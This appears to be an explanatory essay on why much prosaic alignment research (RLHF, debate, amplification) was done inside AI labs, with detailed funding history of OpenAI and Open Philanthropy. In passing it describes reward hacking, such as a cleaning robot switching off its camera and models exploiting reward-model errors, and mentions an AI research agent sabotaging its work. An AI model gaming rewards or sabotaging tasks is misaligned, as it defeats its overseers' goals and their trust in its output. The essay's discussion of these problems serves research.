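# Why so much prosaic alignment research was done inside AI labs rather than paid for by philanthropy

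## What is prosaic alignment, and what is claimed about who paid for it?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. This definition concerns a system's aims, not its competence, so an assistant that misreads a request and orders the wrong part is still aligned if it was trying to help. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed this definition in 2018. He had already made the case in November 2016 for prosaic alignment, which is alignment research that assumes advanced AI will come from methods like those already in use and therefore works with existing machine-learning systems.

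Much of the best-known work of this kind has come from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, companies that also build the most capable AI systems (labs, for short). One explanation is that the labs' safety teams did the work on their employers' budgets, so philanthropists had little need to pay for it. If so, judging the field by its grants misses part of its work.

### Two kinds of alignment research

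Christiano started from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to match people across most intellectual tasks, might be built with known learning algorithms and far more data and computation, without any new idea about how intelligence works. He gave this "prosaic AGI" a chance above 10%, and thought it would most likely come from reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts itself to earn more reward. Programmers could already write down a reward for winning a game, but nobody knew how to write one for doing what the operator wants, and Christiano saw no reason to think they would learn how by building the system.

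He also thought the work could start immediately, because the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as a network's architecture. In the worst case, he argued, every possible design would need a completely different approach to alignment. If the most likely design has probability *p*, researchers who work on it today have a chance *p* of working on the right problem, so knowing the design in advance would make them at most 1/*p* times as productive. If *p* is a quarter, waiting to learn the design would make them at most four times as productive, and they would lose the years spent waiting.

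Christiano's other main reason concerned timelines, or estimates of when AI with very large effects on the world will arrive. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if such AI arrived within 15 years. Present methods were also most likely to be the ones that mattered if it arrived soon.

Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, thought prosaic alignment was probably hopeless because people would first have to understand intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that claims like "nobody can solve this" are very hard to establish. He added that if this one were true, the world would need to know early, because avoiding catastrophe would then depend on coordination between AI developers. The two sides also had different goals. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI wants to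 guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano would settle for leaving the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built it.

MIRI's preferred alternative is agent foundations, mathematical research on how ideal agents reason and make decisions, which is meant to hold whatever method produces advanced AI. A typical problem is what rules should govern guesses about mathematics, such as whether the googolth digit of π is a seven. Standard probability theory requires an ideal reasoner to answer with probability 0 or 1, since the answer follows from the axioms, but any reasoner short of time would sensibly say one in ten. A mathematician can work on this problem with pen and paper, and a good answer would apply to any reasoner.

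A typical prosaic problem, by contrast, is how to train a language model to summarise a book accurately when no one rating the summaries has time to read it. Developers can train a model to summarise documents by having people rate its summaries and rewarding the model for high ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But a rater who has not read the document will reward a summary that merely sounds right. Developers look for solutions by training models and measuring what happens, so they need models to experiment on.

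Sorting the two kinds of work by employer would be a mistake, because counting everything from MIRI as agent foundations would misclassify its 2016 machine-learning agenda. Taylor (2016) set out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems, several of which already interested mainstream machine-learning researchers. The test was whether a solution would still work on systems far more capable than those of the day.

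The boundary of prosaic alignment is also loose. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a catalogue of active research agendas, replaces the term with "iterative alignment", on the principle that a name should be acceptable to the people it describes. The new term is also narrower, covering work that adjusts a model's outputs by methods such as RLHF. Interpretability (working out what a trained model computes internally) has its own heading, although most of it is prosaic by Christiano's definition.

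Other people would narrow the category from the opposite side. In the discussion under *PSA*, a post whose full title says that almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment, one commenter reconstructs the sceptics' reasoning: methods that work on today's models tell us little about superintelligent ones, so the word "alignment" should be kept for the problem of aligning superintelligence. The commenter only half believes this. Anyone who fully believed it would not count most of the labs' work as alignment research, and would exclude it before asking who paid for the rest.

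### Who performs, who pays and who decides

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, covers most of the few organisations in this history. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations and is now a public benefit corporation with outside investors. DeepMind, a start-up founded in 2010, became a subsidiary of Google. Dario Amodei left OpenAI, where he had led safety work, and started Anthropic in 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI under another name in 2000, and it has since moved from research into policy. University groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, combine academic posts with grants.

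Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in the period. According to Campos and Schiff, it had granted $330 million to the field by 2023. Smaller funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals.

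Who performs a piece of research, who pays for it and who decides what to study are separate questions. A lab that spends its own money on staff and computing usually fills all three roles. Even then, the people who decide what to study may be less senior than an outsider would guess. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on his researchers: "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". A chief executive has reasons to say this, but the remark is still a reason not to assume that a company's research programme follows directly from its strategy.

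Grants separate the people who pay for research from those who do it. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page describes a fund that supports independent researchers with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists, including Tallinn. A third party, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. The Forum, which is the labs' industry body, took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund started in late 2023 with over $10 million, and reviewers picked one cohort from more than 100 proposals. None of this mix of lab and philanthropic money paid for a lab's own safety team.

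A single line of research can have a similar mix of funders. Arb Research puts the number of people working on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model) at between 10 and 50, and lists their funders as Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation, two government institutes and several companies.

Christiano has held more than one of these roles. According to Filan (2021), he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, went to OpenAI and later ran its language-model alignment team. He has also been a small funder. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note to applicants, he expected his money to go to topics outside the usual paradigms of machine learning, or to researchers with unusual backgrounds. The best-known advocate of prosaic work therefore did it as a lab employee but looked for other work to fund as a donor. This would make sense if he thought conventional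 machine-learning work had other backers, though he may simply have liked unusual projects.

### Three claims in one

The account at the start of this section contains three claims that need separate evidence. The performance claim is that labs did much of the prosaic work. The payment claim is that they paid for that work from their own budgets. The measurement claim is that grant shares therefore misstate the field allocation. A grant share is the fraction of philanthropic AI safety grants, by value, that goes to one kind of research. The field allocation is how all the people and money in alignment research, whoever pays, are divided between kinds of research.

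The performance claim can be true even if the payment claim is false. OpenAI could have done a great deal of prosaic research on donors' money in its nonprofit years, and Open Philanthropy did give it $30 million. Campos and Schiff report the defence that OpenAI would otherwise have raised money slightly earlier or from somebody else. That may be right about what the grant changed, but the grant still counts as philanthropic money. The reverse is also possible. Labs might pay all the costs of their own safety teams while universities produce most of the prosaic research.

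The measurement claim does not follow even when the other two hold. Write *G* for total grants and *g* for the fraction of them that goes to prosaic work. Write *B* for the labs' internal spending on alignment, leaving out any grants they received, and *b* for the prosaic fraction of that. If nobody else pays for anything, the prosaic share of the whole field exceeds the grant share by

*B* / (*G* + *B*) × (*b* − *g*).

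The error is thus the hidden share of total spending multiplied by the difference between the prosaic shares of hidden spending and grants. In an invented example, grants total $40 million, half of it for prosaic work, so the grant share is 50%. If labs spend another $40 million, all on prosaic work, the true share is 75%, and the grant share is badly off. If they spend $4 million, all on prosaic work, the true share is under 55%, and hardly anybody would notice the error. If half of the labs' spending goes to prosaic work, the grant share is exactly right however much they spend.

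The measurement claim can also hold without counting the labs' research. Governments pay for a good deal of university research on the robustness and transparency of machine-learning systems, and if that counts as alignment, it too will be missing from a record of philanthropic grants.

Funding and headcount are both hard to measure. Funders often give to other funders, so some money may appear in more than one row of the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of who gives what. Large grants also cover several years. Open Philanthropy's $11 million grant to the Berkeley centre in 2021 was for five years, so a tally by year of award overstates funding in 2021 and understates it in the next four years. Counts of people, in full-time equivalents (FTE, the work of one person employed full time), are even rougher. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimates 1 to 10 FTE for one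 small theory agenda, and a commenter correcting the entry put it at two. The estimate for iterative alignment fell from over 1,000 FTE in the 2024 edition to over 500 "in some sense" a year later, though it seems unlikely that half the people left.

Labs' share of the field also looks larger in dollars than in number of researchers, because labs pay more per researcher than nonprofits do.

### Why philanthropists did not pay for more of it

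Even if all three claims are true, they don't settle why philanthropists did not pay for more prosaic work outside the labs. The account attributes this to crowding out, in which a funder gives less to an activity because someone else already pays for it. There are three competing possible explanations: too few people outside the labs could have used the money well, outsiders lacked the computing power and access to large models that the work required, or funders expected advanced AI to be decades away and saw no urgency. Each of the four explanations should have left different evidence.

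| Explanation | When prosaic work outside the labs should grow | Where the work should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | When labs cut their safety teams or neglect a topic | Grants go to whatever the labs leave alone |
| Too few grantees | Some years after funders start paying for training, or at once when experienced staff leave a lab | Around the few people able to lead a team |
| Too little computing power and model access | When hardware gets cheaper, or developers release models or sell access to them | Large-model experiments in labs, small-model work and theory anywhere |
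| Long timelines | When funders revise their forecasts, whatever the labs are spending | Wherever the people in charge expect advanced AI soon, labs included |

One explanation is that philanthropists had too few people to fund. This fits Campos and Schiff's description of early funders backing people without the usual signs of credibility, because the field had no curriculum, degrees or track record. But that was true of agent foundations at least as much as of prosaic work, so it doesn't explain why the shortage would be worse on the prosaic side. The obvious reason would be competition from lab salaries. Funders may also have partly caused the shortage. A commenter under *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* argues that when very few people can make a useful contribution, the remedy is to spend more on finding and training them.

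The explanation based on computing power has a timing problem. Campos and Schiff describe the companies' great advantage in data, infrastructure and pay mainly as part of the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, at the very end of the years in question, although they also say that OpenAI's early safety researchers had the best models of their day. If labs already dominated prosaic work when a respectable experiment fitted on one or two graphics cards, hardware cannot be the main reason for their dominance.

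Christiano's reasoning supports the timelines explanation, since a funder who thought advanced AI was forty years away would discount much of his case for hurrying. But that funder should have been equally unenthusiastic about prosaic work inside a lab, so grants to labs are an important test of this explanation.

The explanations can all be true at once, and Christiano's career may fit all of them. When he joined OpenAI, he no longer needed a grant, philanthropists had one fewer person to fund, and he gained access to large models at an employer whose purpose was to build AGI. He left after 2020 to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose research leaned towards theory and so needed less computing power.

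## Which prosaic research came from the labs, and which from outside?

The best-known prosaic papers of 2016 to 2022 mostly deal with how to train a system on goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. Labs produced nearly all of them, but the paper that set the agenda came from both labs and universities. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five problems that researchers could start testing on the systems of the day. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, which was then separate from DeepMind, and the others worked at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI.

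"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room (a negative side effect), or shut off its camera because it earns reward for seeing no mess (reward hacking). It can't ask the staff about every object it wants to throw away, so it has to learn from occasional checks (scalable oversight). It should try out new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into a socket (safe exploration), and habits that are safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

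*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* drew on a large academic literature, surveying 170 papers according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). Amodei and colleagues found plenty of earlier work on safe exploration and distributional shift, but much less on side effects and reward hacking, where the designer has written down the wrong objective. The labs' later papers were mostly about getting the objective right.

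### Learning a goal from people's choices

By June 2017 Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano had joined a third author of *Concrete Problems*, John Schulman, at OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano worked with three DeepMind researchers and Tom Brown, who gave no employer, on the experiment that brought RLHF to modern neural networks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes side by side:

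1. An agent acts in a game or simulation. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains it, but the reward comes from a second neural network, the reward model, which starts out knowing nothing about the goal.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call a tie or decline to compare them.
3. A supervised-learning algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit the choices made so far, and the agent continues training on the improved rewards.

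The link between choices and rewards is a formula. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Because people make mistakes even on obvious pairs, the researchers also assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random.

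"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested a way of training an agent from people's choices between pairs of short video clips, using eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The agent never saw the true reward, which the researchers used only to score the results. With 700 human choices per task, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. The Atari games were harder. After 5,500 choices the agent had learned a good deal on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro it beat the standard algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. Contractors spent 30 minutes to five hours on each task, and the computing for an Atari run cost about $25.

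The method was meant for goals that have no reward function, such as a backflip. The researchers made 900 choices in under an hour, and a simulated robot learned to flip, land upright and do it again. But when they collected all the choices at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, so people had to keep judging as the agent's behaviour changed.

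Academics had already invented most of the techniques. Christiano and colleagues credited their basic approach to papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and their way of asking for feedback to Aaron Wilson and colleagues (2012). W. Bradley Knox had written a doctoral thesis on learning from human-generated reward at the University of Texas at Austin. The labs made the idea work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. The robots in the 2017 paper had dozens of degrees of freedom, compared with four in Akrour's continuous problems.

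### Tasks that people cannot judge

RLHF depends on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad. In 2018, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published three proposals for handling tasks where people can't do this unaided.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, and rewarding each system in training only for winning. All three authors worked at OpenAI. They hypothesized that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose one system states exactly how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. No judge could count them, but the system can be required to give the count for each half of the range. If its total is wrong, its opponent can point to a half where the count is wrong. They then split that half, and repeat the process until they disagree about a single number that the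 judge can test.

In theory, even if a judge can make only quick (polynomial-time) checks, perfect debaters could lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The experimental evidence was much thinner. In the paper's one experiment, a program's accuracy at identifying a handwritten digit from six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal.

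OpenAI's other proposal was amplification, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). An expert splits a hard question into easier ones, passes these to copies of the AI system and combines their answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. In the experiments, the system learned five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, almost as fast as a system trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program played the expert, so the experiments couldn't show whether people can split up real problems this way.

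DeepMind contributed a research agenda. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggested training agents on human feedback and then having those agents help people evaluate the next, more capable agent. The plan assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it, and the paper stresses that success is not guaranteed. Five of the authors worked at DeepMind, and David Krueger, from the Montreal research institute Mila, did his part as a DeepMind intern.

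Work on debate continued outside and inside the labs. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute modelled this kind of debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) fixed a weakness in the original game, in which an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. By then Geoffrey Irving had moved to Google DeepMind, where his two co-authors also worked. More recently, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set out what a company would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI research agent from sabotaging its work.

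### From summaries to assistants

OpenAI then applied RLHF to language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, who belonged to or worked with the Reflection team led by Christiano, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model on them. They used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). People preferred this model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The models trained with feedback also wrote longer summaries, and at 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training.

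A language model can learn to exploit errors in its reward model, so the researchers charged it for drifting away from its original behaviour. For a summary *y* of a post *x*, the full reward was

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)].

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *π* and *π*₀ are the probabilities that the new and original models give to the summary, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for a summary that the original model would hardly ever have written. This keeps the new model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

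*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost any request, producing models called InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors first wrote good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, to imitate those responses, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked the model's responses to prompts from a set of 33,000, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, they trained the language model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the models.

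Contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time. On tasks where answers should have come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced toxic text about a quarter less often when asked to be respectful, but did not do significantly better on tests of social bias. RLHF made the models worse at some standard tasks, such as translation from French, though mixing in some of GPT-3's original training largely fixed this.

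"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, and all 20 authors did the work at OpenAI. It was plainly both alignment research and product development, since it used customers' requests to make a product that customers liked better. Someone who thinks alignment should mean work on superintelligent systems might call it only product development. This overlap makes it hard to say how much of a lab's spending on such a project should count as alignment research.

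Anthropic was by then doing very similar work. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and began with the simplest method they could think of, a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The prompt improved behaviour while barely reducing large models' abilities, though it made small models perform worse. They argued that researchers had once had a good excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because there was no capable general-purpose AI to work on, but that large language models had removed that excuse.

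Four months later Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants of up to 52 billion parameters. Some contractors asked the models for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the models were then trained to avoid. The two goals conflicted enough that a preference model trained on only one did much worse than chance at judging the other. Bai and colleagues also retrained their models roughly every week on fresh conversations, which OpenAI's team had not done for InstructGPT. RLHF made their small models worse on standard tests and their larger ones better. In December 2022 Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which starts from models that RLHF has made helpful and uses AI feedback to make them harmless.

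### How the teams formed and split

The same few people appear on many of these papers under different employers. Amodei moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, co-wrote the summarisation paper there in September 2020, and was at Anthropic when its first assistant paper came out in December 2021. His co-authors on that paper included Chris Olah, who had led *Concrete Problems* with him, and Tom Brown from the 2017 experiment. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI and had joined Anthropic by the time it was published. The departures that created Anthropic divided OpenAI's staff between two companies, so prosaic work stayed inside the labs. The two companies published papers on closely related assistants a month apart in the spring of 2022.

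OpenAI rebuilt its team partly by hiring from DeepMind. Jan Leike worked on the 2017 experiment and the reward-modelling agenda at DeepMind, and by 2022 he co-led OpenAI's alignment team. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind.

Christiano was the main exception, since he went from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center. When Filan interviewed him there, he also sat on the board of the research nonprofit Ought and advised Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, on technical questions. He had led much of OpenAI's prosaic work, so Open Philanthropy probably knew well what the labs were doing.

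### The work done outside

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, was the largest academic group working explicitly on alignment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, describes the group's best-known early idea, which treats alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does.

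At first, researchers could solve only tiny versions of the game, because the number of options to consider grew exponentially with the range of things the human might want. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed that exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows the goal. In the larger games this made solvable, the human's best strategy was to choose actions that made the goal clear to the robot.

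The labs knew this work well. Amodei and colleagues had discussed it as a possible remedy for side effects, and Christiano and colleagues described their 2017 method as a special case in which the human can communicate only by stating preferences. University theory and lab experiments were to some extent part of the same research programme.

The 2016 Berkeley paper also had unusually varied backers, including DARPA (the US military's research agency), Berkeley's Deep Drive centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The US National Science Foundation paid for Hadfield-Menell's fellowship.

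Jacob Steinhardt, the Stanford author of *Concrete Problems* (2016), later ran a research group at Berkeley that worked on the robustness and measurement of machine learning systems. In 2021 he and his student Dan Hendrycks published a successor to that agenda with co-authors from Google and OpenAI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists the successor's four headings as robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety covers risks from the setting in which people use a system, such as cyberattacks that AI makes worse. The three topics other than alignment were closer to established academic fields. Hendrycks held fellowships from both the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, so here too government and philanthropic money supported the same research.

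Outsiders also built many of the tests that labs used on their own models. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a broad knowledge exam written by Hendrycks, Steinhardt and others. Researchers at Oxford and OpenAI wrote TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI used it. These made it easier for the labs to show that their methods helped, though the tests are rarely counted as breakthroughs in alignment.

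Ought, a group outside the labs, studied factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes as having a person break a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. OpenAI's amplification experiments had left open whether people could do this well. The answer mattered to OpenAI because amplification would be of little use if people were bad at dividing up problems. Ought used human participants in place of AI systems, so it could study the question without training any model.

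Redwood Research, another nonprofit, ran experiments more like the labs' own. For *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), contractors spent months writing passages designed to fool a filter meant to block descriptions of injuries, and the researchers retrained the filter on the passages that got through. Christiano had proposed the project. Daniel Ziegler and Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the paper, had worked with him at OpenAI, Ziegler on summarisation and Shlegeris on amplification. John Schulman and Leike of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic commented on drafts. Former lab staff could evidently do prosaic work in a nonprofit soon after leaving, at least when the models were fairly small.

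The paper lists Redwood as its funder, and Open Philanthropy was a major donor to both Redwood and Ought. So philanthropists did pay for prosaic research outside the labs, including some by people OpenAI had trained.

Universities also did some interpretability research. In 2021 researchers at the Berkeley centre divided the neurons of trained networks into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Trained networks divided more cleanly than random ones, which suggests they may contain parts that people could study separately.

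### Counting the names

The table gives the employers of everyone who signed the nine papers in the main line of work, at the time they did it.

| Subject and year | Paper by | Authors | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five safety problems, 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | 6 | Google Brain 3, Stanford 1, Berkeley 1, OpenAI 1 |
| Learning from preferences, 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | 6 | DeepMind 3, OpenAI 2, none given 1 |
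| Debate, 2018 | Irving and colleagues | 3 | OpenAI 3 |
| Amplification, 2018 | Christiano and colleagues | 3 | OpenAI 3 |
| Reward modelling, 2018 | Leike and colleagues | 6 | DeepMind 5, Mila 1 (as a DeepMind intern) |
| Summarisation, 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | 9 | OpenAI 9 |
| First Anthropic assistant, 2021 | Askell and colleagues | 22 | Anthropic 22 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | 20 | OpenAI 20 |
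| Anthropic's RLHF assistant, 2022 | Bai and colleagues | 31 | Anthropic 31 |

Staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic account for 99 of the 106 names, though many people are counted more than once. It is therefore right to say that labs did most of the work that later researchers built on in learning from human feedback and in supervising tasks too hard for people to judge. The count is much weaker evidence about prosaic research as a whole. Large engineering projects have long author lists, which raises the labs' share. The last three papers supply 73 of the names, and without them the share falls from 93% to 79%.

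The choice of papers matters more than the arithmetic. These papers are famous partly because their methods went into widely used products, so a list of famous papers favours the companies that sell those products. University work on robustness and most of the Berkeley centre's output are spread over a great many smaller papers, none of which made the list. The list therefore overstates the labs' share of the total effort. Counting unpublished research inside the labs would raise their share, but there would have to be a very large amount of it for 93% to be a fair estimate for the whole field.

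## Whose money paid for the labs' safety teams?

An author list shows where researchers worked, but not where their employers got the money. This matters little for DeepMind, because Google bought it in 2014 and had the money to cover its safety researchers' salaries throughout the period. OpenAI, however, was a charity funded by donations until 2019, and several of Anthropic's first investors were also major donors to AI safety nonprofits.

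### OpenAI's years as a charity

OpenAI started with no products or commercial revenue. In a post defending a planned change of legal structure, OpenAI (2024) said it had received $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from its co-founder Elon Musk. It also received computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google. Google was also paying the researchers at DeepMind, a rival lab.

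The nonprofit's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show a similar amount of cash, with contributions totaling $130.5 million from 2016 to 2019.

| Year | Contributions to the nonprofit ($ million) | Its expenses ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 |

Musk's share is harder to determine. When OpenAI launched, he urged it to announce $1 billion in commitments and promised to cover whatever others did not, according to an email that OpenAI (2024) published after he sued the company. He later claimed to have given about $100 million. Donors to American nonprofits can stay anonymous, so TechCrunch (2023) tried to set an upper limit on his share by subtracting everyone else's gifts from the total. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (Los Angeles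 Times, 2026) gives a figure of $38 million.

Relying on a few donors was risky. Elon Musk gave OpenAI money every quarter and paid the rent on an office building, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. By OpenAI's account, he withheld his donations in late 2017, while the founders argued over who would control a planned for-profit company. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, then covered salaries and operations.

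OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under half of that. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* quotes Altman's recollection that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring". The major donors included Hoffman's foundation, Gabe Newell of the games company Valve, Amazon's cloud business and Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Another was Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. OpenAI (2018) welcomed Jaan Tallinn and other new donors in February 2018.

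These gifts supported the whole organisation, which worked mostly on making AI more capable. But OpenAI's papers on debate and amplification came out in 2018, so donations were also paying for that research.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

About 22% of the $137 million came from a single grant. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a partnership and $10 million a year for three years that OpenAI could spend as it liked (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Under the partnership, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

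Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research wherever he saw promising work, along with policy analysis and good basic research. Open Philanthropy believed the field would need friendly organisations at the forefront of AI, partly so that safety researchers had somewhere to work. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, and OpenAI appealed to it because it shared Open Philanthropy's values and home city.

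Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was much larger than any other it had recommended in the field. One reason was how important OpenAI might become if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years. Another was that OpenAI had plenty of other income, so Open Philanthropy worried less about providing too much of its budget than it did with its other AI safety grantees.

Nobody can trace general support to a particular team. Dario Amodei earned about $384,000 from OpenAI in 2018, according to ProPublica. At that salary, $10 million would have paid 26 people for a year, while the debate and amplification papers had four authors between them. The accounts are therefore consistent with saying either that Open Philanthropy paid for all of OpenAI's safety researchers with money left over, or that it paid for about a third of everything OpenAI did in 2017, most of which was not safety research.

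Two of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers, Amodei and Christiano, also had close ties to the funder. Both were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties in its account of the grant. It also said it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, whom it did not name. If those advisers included Amodei and Christiano, two OpenAI employees had helped persuade the funder that OpenAI mattered.

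Later critics have worried more about funding an organisation that builds advanced AI than about these ties. They argue that if the grant sped up AI development even slightly, the harm could outweigh a considerable gain in OpenAI's attention to alignment. Some add that Open Philanthropy's endorsement mattered more than its money, because it encouraged people worried about AI risk to work at OpenAI. Defenders think those people did more good than harm, and that a board seat was well worth the grant.

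Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the claim that OpenAI had been bad for the world "highly debatable" and stressed that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in the company's early decisions. It is hard to judge from outside how much he achieved on OpenAI's board. The tax filings list him as a director from 2017 to 2021, so he left well before the board dismissed and reinstated Altman in November 2023.

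The most telling fact about who paid is that the grant began in 2017 with a leading lab asking a philanthropist for money to do safety research. The lab would hardly have asked if its own budget had comfortably covered the work.

### The switch to investors

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI said at the time that the new company employed around 100 people in capabilities, safety and policy, so the safety team moved with everyone else. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit above that would go to the nonprofit.

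The first round raised over $100 million, and Microsoft then invested $1 billion, about seven times all the cash donors had given. A little of the investment was charitable money too, since the first investors included a charitable foundation as well as the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, according to Fortune (2019).

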